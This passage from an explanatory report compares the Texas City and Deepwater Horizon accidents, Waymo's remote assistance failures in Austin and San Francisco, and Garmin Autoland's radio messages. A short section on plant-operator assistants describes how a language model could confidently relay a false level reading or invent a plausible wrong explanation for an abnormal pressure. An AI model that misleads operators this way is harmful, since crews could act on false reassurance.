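| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 95 feet | 117 feet | 140 feet |

The mass balance underestimates the level because the tower started fuller than the transmitter showed and because liquid expands as it heats up. It was still accurate enough to reveal a problem. Within an hour and a half, it differed from the transmitter's reading by more than 40 feet, far more than rounding or a slightly inaccurate flow meter could explain.

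The board operator had access to all the figures he needed, but inflow and outflow were on separate screens, and the control system did not calculate the balance. The startup procedure did not call for this calculation or explain how to do it, and investigators found no sign that his training had covered it. He was also running three units alone. BP had assessed that they took up 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when all were running normally. It was his 29th 12-hour shift in a row, and he had been sleeping five or six hours a night.

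He eventually noticed that no heavy raffinate was leaving, discussed it with the lead operator at about 12:42, and began opening the valve. They had found the right clue, but they treated it as a flow that needed correcting and did not ask where three hours of feed had gone. Heavy raffinate started to leave at 12:59. It was hot and warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, which made the liquid in the tower expand faster. Nobody had stopped the feed, and the tower overflowed at 1:14. Relief valves sent the liquid to an old vent stack that was open to the air, and the vapour ignited six minutes later.

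### The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon's crew had finished drilling the Macondo well, in about 5,000 feet of water, and were preparing to seal it temporarily and leave. The weight of the drilling mud had helped to hold back the oil and gas. The crew were about to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is far lighter, so they first had to know whether the new cement at the bottom of the well would hold on its own.

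They checked this with a negative pressure test, which has its own section in the presidential commission's *Chief Counsel's Report*. The crew lower the pressure inside the well and watch for anything coming in. They do this by replacing a tall column of mud with seawater, according to gCaptain's *How AUVs Are Used To Spot Oil Plumes After A Spill*. At Macondo they pumped seawater down the drill pipe to a depth of 8,367 feet. They then closed a thick rubber ring around the pipe at the seabed, so that the mud above it, in the wide pipe leading up to the rig, no longer pressed on the well. Finally, they released the remaining pressure at the top and waited. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. If the pressure builds up again, oil or gas is probably getting in.

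The crew could watch the well through two pipes. One was the drill pipe. The other was the kill line, a narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the seabed and enters the well below the rubber ring. For either one,

pressure at the top = pressure in the well − weight of the liquid column

If both contain seawater and connect to the same part of the well, they should show the same pressure at the top. A witness made the same point in testimony included in *Negative Test Protocols*, an appendix to the material on Macondo from BSEE, the US offshore regulator. The crew could therefore check one gauge against the other.

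The first attempt began at about 5 p.m. The crew let the pressure out of the drill pipe more than once, and each time it came back. In a later test, the drill pipe showed 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi) and the kill line zero, according to a congressional committee's account quoted in emptywheel's *BP fixed a negative pressure test before the well blew* (2010). James Dupree, BP's senior vice president for the Gulf, told the committee's staff that neither test was satisfactory.

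The pressure reading on the drill pipe was accurate, because oil and gas were pushing past the cement. It is less certain why the kill line showed no pressure. The crew had pumped a heavy fluid, called a spacer, between the mud and the seawater, and BP's *Accident Investigation Report* (2010) illustrates how some of it might have moved into the kill line. Its weight would have lowered the pressure at the top of the line, and its thickness could have blocked the line. The crew might also have left a valve closed. In any of these cases, the zero reading on the kill line was not evidence that the well was sealed.

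### The "bladder effect"

The men on the rig noticed that the gauge readings conflicted, and they argued about it. According to survivors, Jason Anderson, a senior member of the drilling crew, explained the 1,400 psi as a "bladder effect". He thought the mud above the rubber ring was pressing down on it, and the ring was passing some of that pressure to the fluid below and so to the drill pipe. Anderson died in the explosion, so his reasoning is known only from other people's accounts.

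The experts whom the presidential commission consulted rejected this explanation. It is plausible on the surface, because rubber flexes and the mud was heavy, but the fluid below the ring was also connected to the kill line, so any pressure passed through the ring should have appeared on both gauges. Letting out a little fluid should also have relieved the pressure for good, as it does in a squeezed container, but the drill pipe's pressure rose again each time the crew released it.

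Several things made the explanation easier to accept. Anderson was experienced and respected, and he reportedly said that he had seen the effect before. BP's two representatives on the rig, who had to approve the test, had no better explanation. The shift also changed during the argument, and Anderson took over from a supervisor who had been convinced that something was wrong. Information was lost at Texas City because nobody wrote it down at the handover, while the handover on the rig removed a man who would have kept questioning the explanation.

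Neither BP nor Transocean, which owned the rig, had a detailed procedure for interpreting the test, and US regulations did not require one. BP's night representative wanted a further test on the kill line, the line named in BP's plan for the regulator. The crew opened it and watched for 30 minutes. Nothing flowed, and at about 8 p.m. they declared the test a success, although the drill pipe was still at 1,400 psi.

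That last test repeated the more reassuring of two conflicting measurements, so it was not the independent check it seemed to be. The crew needed to find out why the gauges differed, which they could not do by watching one of them for another half hour. The commission thought the crew had started by assuming the well could not be flowing, and had kept testing and explaining until the results seemed to fit that assumption.

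There was one more chance shortly before 9 p.m., when BP's night representative mentioned the readings in a phone call to an engineer in Houston. The engineer later said he replied that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. The representative told him that the crew had dealt with it, and the engineer did not press him further. His objection was correct, and he made it nearly an hour before the explosion. But he was responding to a spoken summary in which the problem was described as already settled, and his role did not require him to approve the result. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) uses both this call and the disagreement between the gauges as case studies in "non-technical skills", such as communication and decision-making.

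The crew needed to discuss the strange reading to interpret it, and someone had to propose an explanation. But nobody asked what else would be true if the explanation was right. Asking that would have led them straight to the kill line, because the bladder effect should have raised its pressure too.

### Remedies for handovers, displays and tests

BP already had evidence on how to improve shift handovers before the explosion at its Texas City refinery. In the 1990s, researchers studied handovers at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, where operators wrote in plain lined notebooks with no guidance on what to include. Some wrote a lot and others hardly anything. With the operators' help, BP introduced structured logbooks with headings for safety, maintenance, technical problems and unfinished work, and trained people to receive information as well as pass it on. Afterwards, operators wrote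 more about maintenance and technical problems, flagged safety issues and recorded times more consistently, and their logs were easier to read.

This is encouraging, but it comes from one refinery, and the Chemical Safety Board's summary reports improvements only in what people wrote, not in how well the next shift understood the plant or how many accidents it had. A form also can't record something nobody has noticed. A heading for the level might have produced the entry "99%", which was wrong. A heading for alarms would have been more useful, since it might have made the night operator wonder why only one of the two had sounded.

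The board recommended that the refinery show the mass balance of its distillation towers on the control screens, fit several level gauges and automatic controls, and assign an extra board operator to startups. It made no separate recommendation to the refinery about handovers, although it had counted the poor handover among the underlying failures.

British regulators had given this advice about displays before. In 1994, operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a tower for several hours while almost none left, and the overflow led to an explosion. The regulators then recommended that companies, including BP, use screens that gave an overview of the whole process and, where appropriate, a mass balance. Neither accident report measures how much such a display helps. The calculation in the table suggests that it would have helped a great deal at Texas City if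 someone had been looking at it or the system had sounded an alarm when the figures did not add up.

Extra instruments are less helpful if nobody maintains them. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, BP overfilled another tower during a startup at Whiting, Indiana. A newly installed level transmitter had failed, and the pressure gauges that might have revealed the problem were not working either. A mass balance has an advantage because it uses flow meters that operators need for other purposes and are more likely to maintain. But flow meters can be wrong too, as the false outflow reading at Texas City showed.

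In October 2010, the US offshore regulator made negative pressure tests compulsory for wells like Macondo. Companies now have to submit their test procedure and criteria for success beforehand, and investigate at once if pressure builds up or fluid flows. Under a rule like this, a crew that sees 1,400 psi on the drill pipe has to treat the test as failed until someone finds the cause. The crew can still discuss what is happening, but they can't carry on just because they have a plausible explanation. It is hard to establish whether the rule has prevented a blowout, because blowouts on this scale are rare and other rules changed at the same time.

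These remedies all make the comparison routine, so it no longer depends on a tired operator becoming suspicious. They also slow startups, which have to stop for every doubtful gauge, and pressure to get on with the job was part of the problem at Texas City. A supervisor there had stopped technicians from checking the alarms the day before because the unit was about to start.

### Language-model assistants for operators

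Could a language model have pointed out the missing liquid or the conflicting gauges? Developers have begun building assistants for plants, and these differ in one important way, which is whether they receive live measurements.

The equipment assistant in *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) uses uploaded manuals to answer questions. In an informal study, its developers asked three people from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, all of whom had worked with manufacturing equipment, to rate its answers to six prepared questions. The questions covered using machines, fixing faults, safety and specifications, and each answer was rated on a five-point scale. Three people's ratings can help developers improve the assistant, but they cannot show whether it helps anyone handle faults better.

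At Texas City, an assistant like this could have shown the board operator that the procedure called for a 50% level and an automatically controlled valve. That would have been useful, though he already knew he was departing from normal written practice, as operators there usually did. If he had asked, it could also have explained how to do a mass balance. But it would have had no information about the shut valve or the liquid pouring in unless he had provided it.

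*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant that does receive live data. An operator types a question, such as whether it is safe to increase reactor power. Software collects current sensor readings, calculates other quantities from them, and adds both to the question before passing it to the language model. The model's answer therefore reflects the facility's current state, or at least the sensors' readings of it.

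That last qualification matters because a similar assistant, given the Texas City transmitter's signal, might have told the operator that the level was 8 feet and falling. It would have repeated the false reading in a confident sentence, much like a colleague relaying what the valve light showed at Three Mile Island. To catch the error, the software would also have to compare inflow with outflow. The calculation stage would be a good place to do that, and ordinary software can do the arithmetic without a language model.

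Other projects give the model more control. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) studies systems in which a language model receives a goal, consults past data or a predictive model of the process, and issues commands to the equipment with a short explanation. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes groups of language-model agents that monitor a plant, use knowledge of that plant to reason about faults, and test a planned response with other tools before carrying it out. *OperAItor* (2026) presents an open-source framework for AI "operator agents" in chemical plants. All three are closer to doing some of the operator's work than to advising the operator. Checking a plan before acting on it is sensible, but the check can still mislead if it starts from a false level reading.

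There therefore seems to be little evidence that these assistants help control-room operators notice a false reading or take a true one seriously. A convincing trial would give operators a simulated plant with either a faulty gauge or a pair of gauges that disagree, and compare how often they found the problem with and without the assistant. It would also have to include cases where the assistant was wrong.

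The Deepwater Horizon case suggests testing whether an assistant would give a convincing but wrong explanation of an abnormal reading. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, and the crew already had one in the bladder effect. An assistant asked why the drill pipe showed 1,400 psi might have given a similar explanation, complete with the mechanics. It would be safer to judge the pressure test by fixed criteria and use the assistant to suggest what the crew should check next.

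## Waymo's robotaxis and the people they ask for help

When the software in one of Waymo's driverless taxis encounters something ambiguous, it can send a question to a person in an office, who may be on another continent. In February 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had more than 3,000 cars in six US cities and about 70 people on duty to answer their questions.

That winter the arrangement failed in two ways. In San Francisco, a blackout led to so many questions that cars waited in the road for answers. In Austin, Texas, a car received a wrong answer and drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

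### How a car asks a question

The industry uses the term *remote assistance* for a distant person giving information or advice to a driverless vehicle, which continues to drive itself. Seven companies described their practice in letters to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared the job to that of a dispatcher who advises a human truck driver about an unusual road closure. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's staff, whom it calls agents, do not watch over any particular car.

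The car's software starts an exchange by sending a request when more context might help. According to Waymo's letter, it may do so even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean, while others concern how to get round an obstacle.

The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents can also rewind the video to see how a situation came about, which they need to do because they were not watching beforehand. They see the scene only through the car's own sensors, so a dirty lens could mislead both the agent and the software.

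The agent may answer yes or no, or choose between options, such as which lane a row of cones is meant to close. They can also draw a path for the car to consider or tell it to use a particular lane. In one of Waymo's examples, a car on a narrow, blocked street has to make room for a truck. Waymo's cars normally keep off private driveways, but the agent's guidance lets this one use a driveway. At Motional and May Mobility, the vehicle often proposes a plan, which the agent approves or replaces.

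The car remains in control while it waits. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, sometimes because the scene has changed. When an answer arrives, the software can act on it, wait or reject it. One of Waymo's videos shows a car holding back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to take a request from another car.

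### Advice and remote driving

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. It has a tool that would let a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

Tesla's letter says that the company goes further, letting its remote staff take direct control of a car if everything else fails. Usually they give advice, alter the car's route or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. They can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving and its software grants access, and they can drive no faster than 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that they can move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a police officer or a company employee to reach it.

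That is an advantage, as events in San Francisco and Austin showed, but it makes the delay in the connection more important. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters, cites research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous with a delay of only 300 milliseconds. At 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. The speed limit keeps this distance short, but Tesla did not tell the senator how long its delay is.

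With remote driving, a person's mistake moves the car directly. With remote assistance, the software is supposed to catch the mistake first.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. The bus was in the right westbound lane and the car was coming the other way, on a street with no central divider. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

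NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, gives the order of events:

1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth driver passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
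5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car had done better than four human drivers until it received the answer. Its sensor data had been enough to justify stopping, and it only needed to stay stopped, but the wrong one-word answer cleared it to go.

The answer was hard to check because the question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that the agent saw another kind of vehicle, or a school bus with its lights off. A pilot's readback at least shows a controller which words the pilot heard, but "No" doesn't show what the agent was looking at. With separate questions about the type of vehicle, the lights and the stop arms, the software could have compared each answer with the car's camera images. An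 agent would also have been less likely to get all three wrong by accident.

Waymo's assurance that its cars can refuse bad advice needs qualifying, because its examples are mostly of suggested paths. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the software can detect the cyclist and wait. But the car in Austin had asked for a fact, apparently because the software could not determine it confidently, so the software had less evidence for rejecting a wrong answer. The collision check probably didn't help either, since a car can illegally pass a school bus when nothing is in its path. Waymo says its cars can still detect and avoid people as they pass a bus. That is important protection, but drivers have to stop because a child may step out with little warning.

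The two possible errors also differ greatly in severity, since a wrong "No" from the agent could have killed a child, while a wrong "Yes" would only have made the car wait briefly. This is a good reason to require more evidence before the car accepts a "No", such as a second agent's opinion or a clear camera image of the stop arms folded away. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking other evidence, and here the car may have relied on a person's advice in much the same way.

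The effect of the agent's answer is uncertain because nobody has published how the software weighed it. The NTSB has not reported what probability the software assigned to the signals being active, whether it treated the agent's answer as final, or whether it checked the stop arms again before moving. There is also no public information on what the agent's screen showed, how long the agent took, or whether the agent misjudged the picture or pressed the wrong button. The passing traffic could have made the bus look inactive, but that is a guess. The NTSB is still working to determine the probable cause.

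Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. A missing licence seems an unlikely explanation because the agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff known to lack US licences work in the Philippines. An outdated picture also seems unlikely, because Waymo's typical delay to its US offices is about 150 milliseconds and the bus was stationary with its arms out both when the car stopped and when it drove on.

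### The recall, and the violations after it

Some of Waymo's trouble with school buses came from its software alone, not from remote staff. On 10 December 2025, a month before the incident on East Oltorf Street, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles for a software fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account to the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, explains how the fault arose.

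Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road while the bus's red lights were still flashing. As on East Oltorf Street, the car slowed or stopped correctly and then drove on too soon, but these errors did not depend on a wrong answer from a person.

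The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then went past. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. By late January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported, Waymo had received at least four more in Austin since the update. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, put the total there at 23, with another nine in Atlanta since May 2025. The Atlanta count starts three months before the faulty release, so that release may not explain all of the cases even before the fix. Waymo and the Austin school district had met in December to go over data on the buses' different light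 patterns, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, criticises that decision in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking services to avoid the buses. Tracking the buses would have been a neat solution, because the cars would have had information that didn't depend on their own cameras or on the agents who look through them.

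Waymo says its record around school buses is better than that of human drivers, but Koopman roughly estimates that it may be ten times worse. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped school buses each group met, which neither claim includes. Counts of violations alone are not much help, because human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year but vastly outnumber Waymo's vehicles.

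In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to find out what caused those later incidents. NHTSA has not reported how many of them involved a remote agent.

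Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where cameras on the buses record violations and a new school year began in August. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if it is detected, which in Atlanta, according to Koopman, requires a person to see it.

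### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers do, but they can also ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests for confirmation arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for a reply then added to the congestion.

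The Voice of San Francisco reported testimony from Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, that the cars had operated well in the early stages of the outage. The overload developed as the outage lasted into the evening and more cars requested confirmation. Queues tend to stay short until requests arrive faster than people can answer them, and then grow for as long as that continues.

Waymo has not published the number of requests, so the following figures are invented. Suppose that 20 agents are available and each request takes 30 seconds, so that together they answer 40 a minute. Once requests arrive faster than that,

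backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes elapsed

wait for a new request = backlog ÷ answers per minute

| Requests per minute (invented) | Backlog after 30 minutes | Wait after 30 minutes | Backlog after an hour | Wait after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Very small | Seconds | Very small | Seconds |
| 42 | 60 | 1.5 minutes | 120 | 3 minutes |
| 45 | 150 | About 4 minutes | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
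| 50 | 300 | 7.5 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |

A 43% increase in requests, from 35 a minute to 50, lengthens the wait from seconds to 15 minutes. If requests then fell back to 35 a minute, the agents would reduce the backlog by only five a minute and would need two hours to clear 600 requests.

A real backlog would grow more slowly than the one in the table in some ways, because a car stuck at one junction can't ask about the next and cars withdraw requests they have resolved themselves. But stopped cars would also add to the backlog by blocking others, some of which would need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He suggested that a system treating each car separately might struggle to work out which one to free first. He had also seen companies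 in the industry handle excess requests in ways that could make delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would.

Staffing for the average day fails in a blackout because the cars all need help for the same reason at the same time. Because they share that reason, giving the whole fleet the information that power was out across the district could have made most of their requests about individual signals unnecessary. Waymo has since said that it is giving its cars this information. It said it had chosen the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was adapting them to a larger fleet.

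Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but it understates the software's part a little. Waymo and the other companies assure regulators that a car can stay safe without an answer from a human, for instance by pulling over if it loses its connection. In San Francisco, however, cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. A car can wait in a long queue for an answer without losing its connection, and Waymo did not state in its letter to Markey how long a car will wait in a lane before it looks for somewhere to park.

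Smith thinks this should affect how regulators classify the cars. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the standard industry scale, meaning that within a defined area the vehicle handles everything, including its own failures, without needing a person to step in. Smith argues that a car may belong at Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane until somebody helps, when a human driver would not.

Eventually Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that, at a hearing in January, the company did not tell California's regulator how many cars had stalled. Local News Matters later put the figure at more than 1,500.

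### What companies told Senator Markey

Markey wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. The table combines answers from their letters and their later correspondence with his office. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and agent.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Reported one-way delay | Where the staff work |
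|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas and California |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
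| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst | United States |

Markey's report treats the range of delays as a serious risk, which would be right for remote driving. For advice, the report acknowledges that no research has established how much delay is dangerous, and the extra tenth of a second from the Philippines is tiny compared with the seconds an agent takes to look at a scene and reply. In San Francisco, the wait for an agent held up the cars.

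About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a local driving licence, good English and training in the rules of the American roads they deal with. Markey objects that a foreign licence does not show knowledge of US traffic law. This is a reasonable concern for questions like the one in Austin, where the answer determines whether the law requires the car to stop. A test on such questions would address the concern more directly than a US licence, which the other companies generally require. Waymo says that agents already have to pass a test for each type of request and requalify every six months. The Austin answer came from an agent in the United States, so an agent's location does not guarantee a correct answer.

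Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo assesses agents on correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends the certificate of anyone who makes a mistake until they have retrained. Measuring handling time could encourage agents to rush questions that need more thought, though it is understandable when cars are waiting.

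None of the companies would disclose how often people help their vehicles. Waymo called the raw number immaterial, because its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, and said that competitors could exploit it. But outsiders can't check whether the cars resolve most requests without that number. Waymo also treated its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, although 3,000 cars and 70 agents on duty give an average of about 43 cars per agent. That average doesn't show how many agents were available to San Francisco on a Saturday night.

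Markey had also asked about any crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional reported no such crashes or near misses. Waymo said the information was confidential. It replied five weeks after the incident on East Oltorf Street and two weeks before the NTSB described that incident publicly. Nobody had crashed there, so the incident may not have fitted Markey's question, but it is the kind of case that would show how well the safeguards work.

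Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its programme in 2025. TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's sites and found that the programme followed the industry's guidelines. An audit of procedures is useful, but it doesn't measure how often agents give wrong answers or how often the cars catch those mistakes. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said when his report came out on 31 March that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill with standards for delay, qualifications and reporting.

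### How police and firefighters reach a driverless car

A police officer can normally get a car to move by waving at the driver, but a robotaxi has no driver. Waymo (2024) says its cars detect sirens and emergency vehicles, respond to hand signals, and have a secure procedure for emergency crews to switch off the automated driving and take the wheel. Officers can also call a hotline. Waymo's most experienced agents, all in the United States, deal with the police, collisions and towing.

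Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers, and its *First Responders* page provides guides and a video. Culver City Police Department's *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024), a bulletin for officers in California, refers them to a guidebook in the watch commander's office, where an officer already at the car cannot easily consult it.

In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer needed about 30 seconds to get into the car. He then took nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to disengage the automated driving and drive the car into a nearby garage. According to Waymo, the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) noted that the officer,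 not a remote agent, moved the car. It also reported that the city had received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo cars since July 2024.

During the San Francisco blackout, the telephone link was also overloaded. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reported that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, said dispatchers had called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Police had to get the cars moved at at least four junctions, sometimes by driving them. Carroll told the city's supervisors that emergency crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the company, Futurism reported.

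Remote assistance and the hotline are separate routes to Waymo's staff, but a citywide emergency increases demand on both. Emergency services need a line that ordinary requests from cars cannot slow down, and probably a way to move a car without making a telephone call.

### Waymo's case for asking people

Asking a person is often sensible. Road crews put out cones in odd patterns, and software developers can't foresee every one, but a person can work out what the crew intended. A car that couldn't ask would have to guess or stay put. Asking usually takes a few seconds, and the car doesn't have to follow the answer.

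Waymo also keeps people out of decisions that must be made faster than they can respond. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The company says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, without requesting human help. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), an agent in Novi then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

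Reliance on people can fall as the software improves. Motional told Markey that in 2022 about 90% of its remote exchanges were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share has since dropped to about 6%. This shows progress on one type of problem, but because these figures are shares, the total number of requests may not have fallen. Motional also trains its software on plans that people have reviewed.

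Waymo's strongest evidence is its report that, over 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. The cars had remote assistance throughout, so the figure reflects cars and agents working together. Waymo calculated the figure itself, and the figure does not count incidents such as a car passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

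The case for asking a person is weaker when they only confirm something the car already has good evidence for. At a dark traffic light, the cars had a workable rule and usually followed it, and the extra check created the queue. In Austin, the car had already stopped, and there was little downside to staying put. It could have waited, without asking anyone, until the children were aboard and the bus had folded in its stop arms.

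## Garmin Autoland, an aircraft system that speaks on the radio but does not listen

Garmin Autoland is an emergency system that lands a small aircraft when its pilot no longer can, and announces its plans over the radio in a synthetic voice. Unlike a Waymo car, it cannot ask a person for help or act on the answer. Its first complete use in a real emergency was in Colorado on 20 December 2025. It broadcast "pilot incapacitation", although the two pilots aboard were conscious.

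US regulators first approved Autoland in 2020. According to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026), more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had it by October 2026.

### From activation to landing

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. According to *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, it can also start automatically after unstable flight, a long period without any action from the pilot, or a loss of cabin pressure. If the cabin loses pressure, an emergency descent mode first turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet by default. Autoland follows if nobody has switched the descent mode off. After an automatic activation, the people on board have two minutes to cancel before the aircraft starts flying itself. A pilot can take back control at any later point by pressing the autopilot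 disconnect button.

Once active, Autoland works through a fixed sequence:

1. It sets the transponder to 7700, the emergency code, and transmits a Mayday call.
2. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain or an obstacle is close, so that controllers can move other traffic.
3. It turns towards the airport it has selected, descending in a holding pattern near the runway if necessary.
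4. It flies a satellite-guided approach and uses a radio altimeter to judge when to raise the nose for landing.
5. It brakes to a stop on the runway and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

Autoland searches for airports within 200 nautical miles, or closer if fuel is short. Twin & Turbine (2023), a magazine for aircraft owners, says the software gives each factor a weight and picks the runway with the best total. The factors include weather, available fuel, runway length, terrain and whether the airport has a control tower. The airport must have a published satellite-based approach, and the software is unlikely to pick one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. If the weather at the chosen airport gets too bad, Autoland picks another.

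Autoland lacks some information that a controller could give a pilot in a sentence. It cannot detect other aircraft, or people and equipment on the runway, and it will not abandon a landing if the runway is blocked. It may land against the flow of traffic. Older versions of the software can also choose a closed runway.

### The messages

The British notice lists the programmed messages, which the table summarises.

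| When | Frequency | Content |
|---|---|---|
| On activation | The pilot's last one | Mayday, the aircraft's registration, and news that an automatic landing system is active |
| After choosing an airport | The pilot's last one | "Pilot incapacitation", position, airport, runway and minutes to landing |
| After choosing an airport, then every five minutes | 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency | The airport and runway |
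| Within 12 nautical miles, every 90 seconds | The airport's own | The same details as the second message |
| After landing | The airport's own and 121.5 MHz | A disabled aircraft is on the runway |
| If it finds no airport | The pilot's last one, then 121.5 MHz | "Pilot incapacitation", and that it is still searching |

Autoland checks that a frequency is free before it transmits, according to *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for the European regulator, EASA. This reduces the risk of a blocked call like the one at Washington, but the check does not interpret what others are saying. Franklin writes that the system cannot act on controllers' instructions, and the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* confirms that it will not change its route in response to them. Garmin's summary describes only outgoing announcements to passengers and controllers.

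Controllers therefore have to move other traffic out of the way. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice since incorporated into the controllers' manual, tells them to treat the automatic broadcast as a declaration of emergency and warns that calls to the aircraft may go unanswered. Someone in a front seat can still talk to controllers through a headset. The automated messages pause while that person speaks and stay off for at least 30 seconds afterwards.

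Published accounts disagree about whether Autoland responds to TCAS resolution advisories. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international controllers' federation, says that Autoland can comply with them, citing a trade magazine. The UK CAA says that Autoland will not respond to them, and the FAA says that TCAS is not linked to Autoland. The two regulators are the better authority. An aircraft that ignores advisories recreates the danger seen at Überlingen, and the CAA warns that the other aircraft's crew may receive a reversed command.

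### The landing in Colorado

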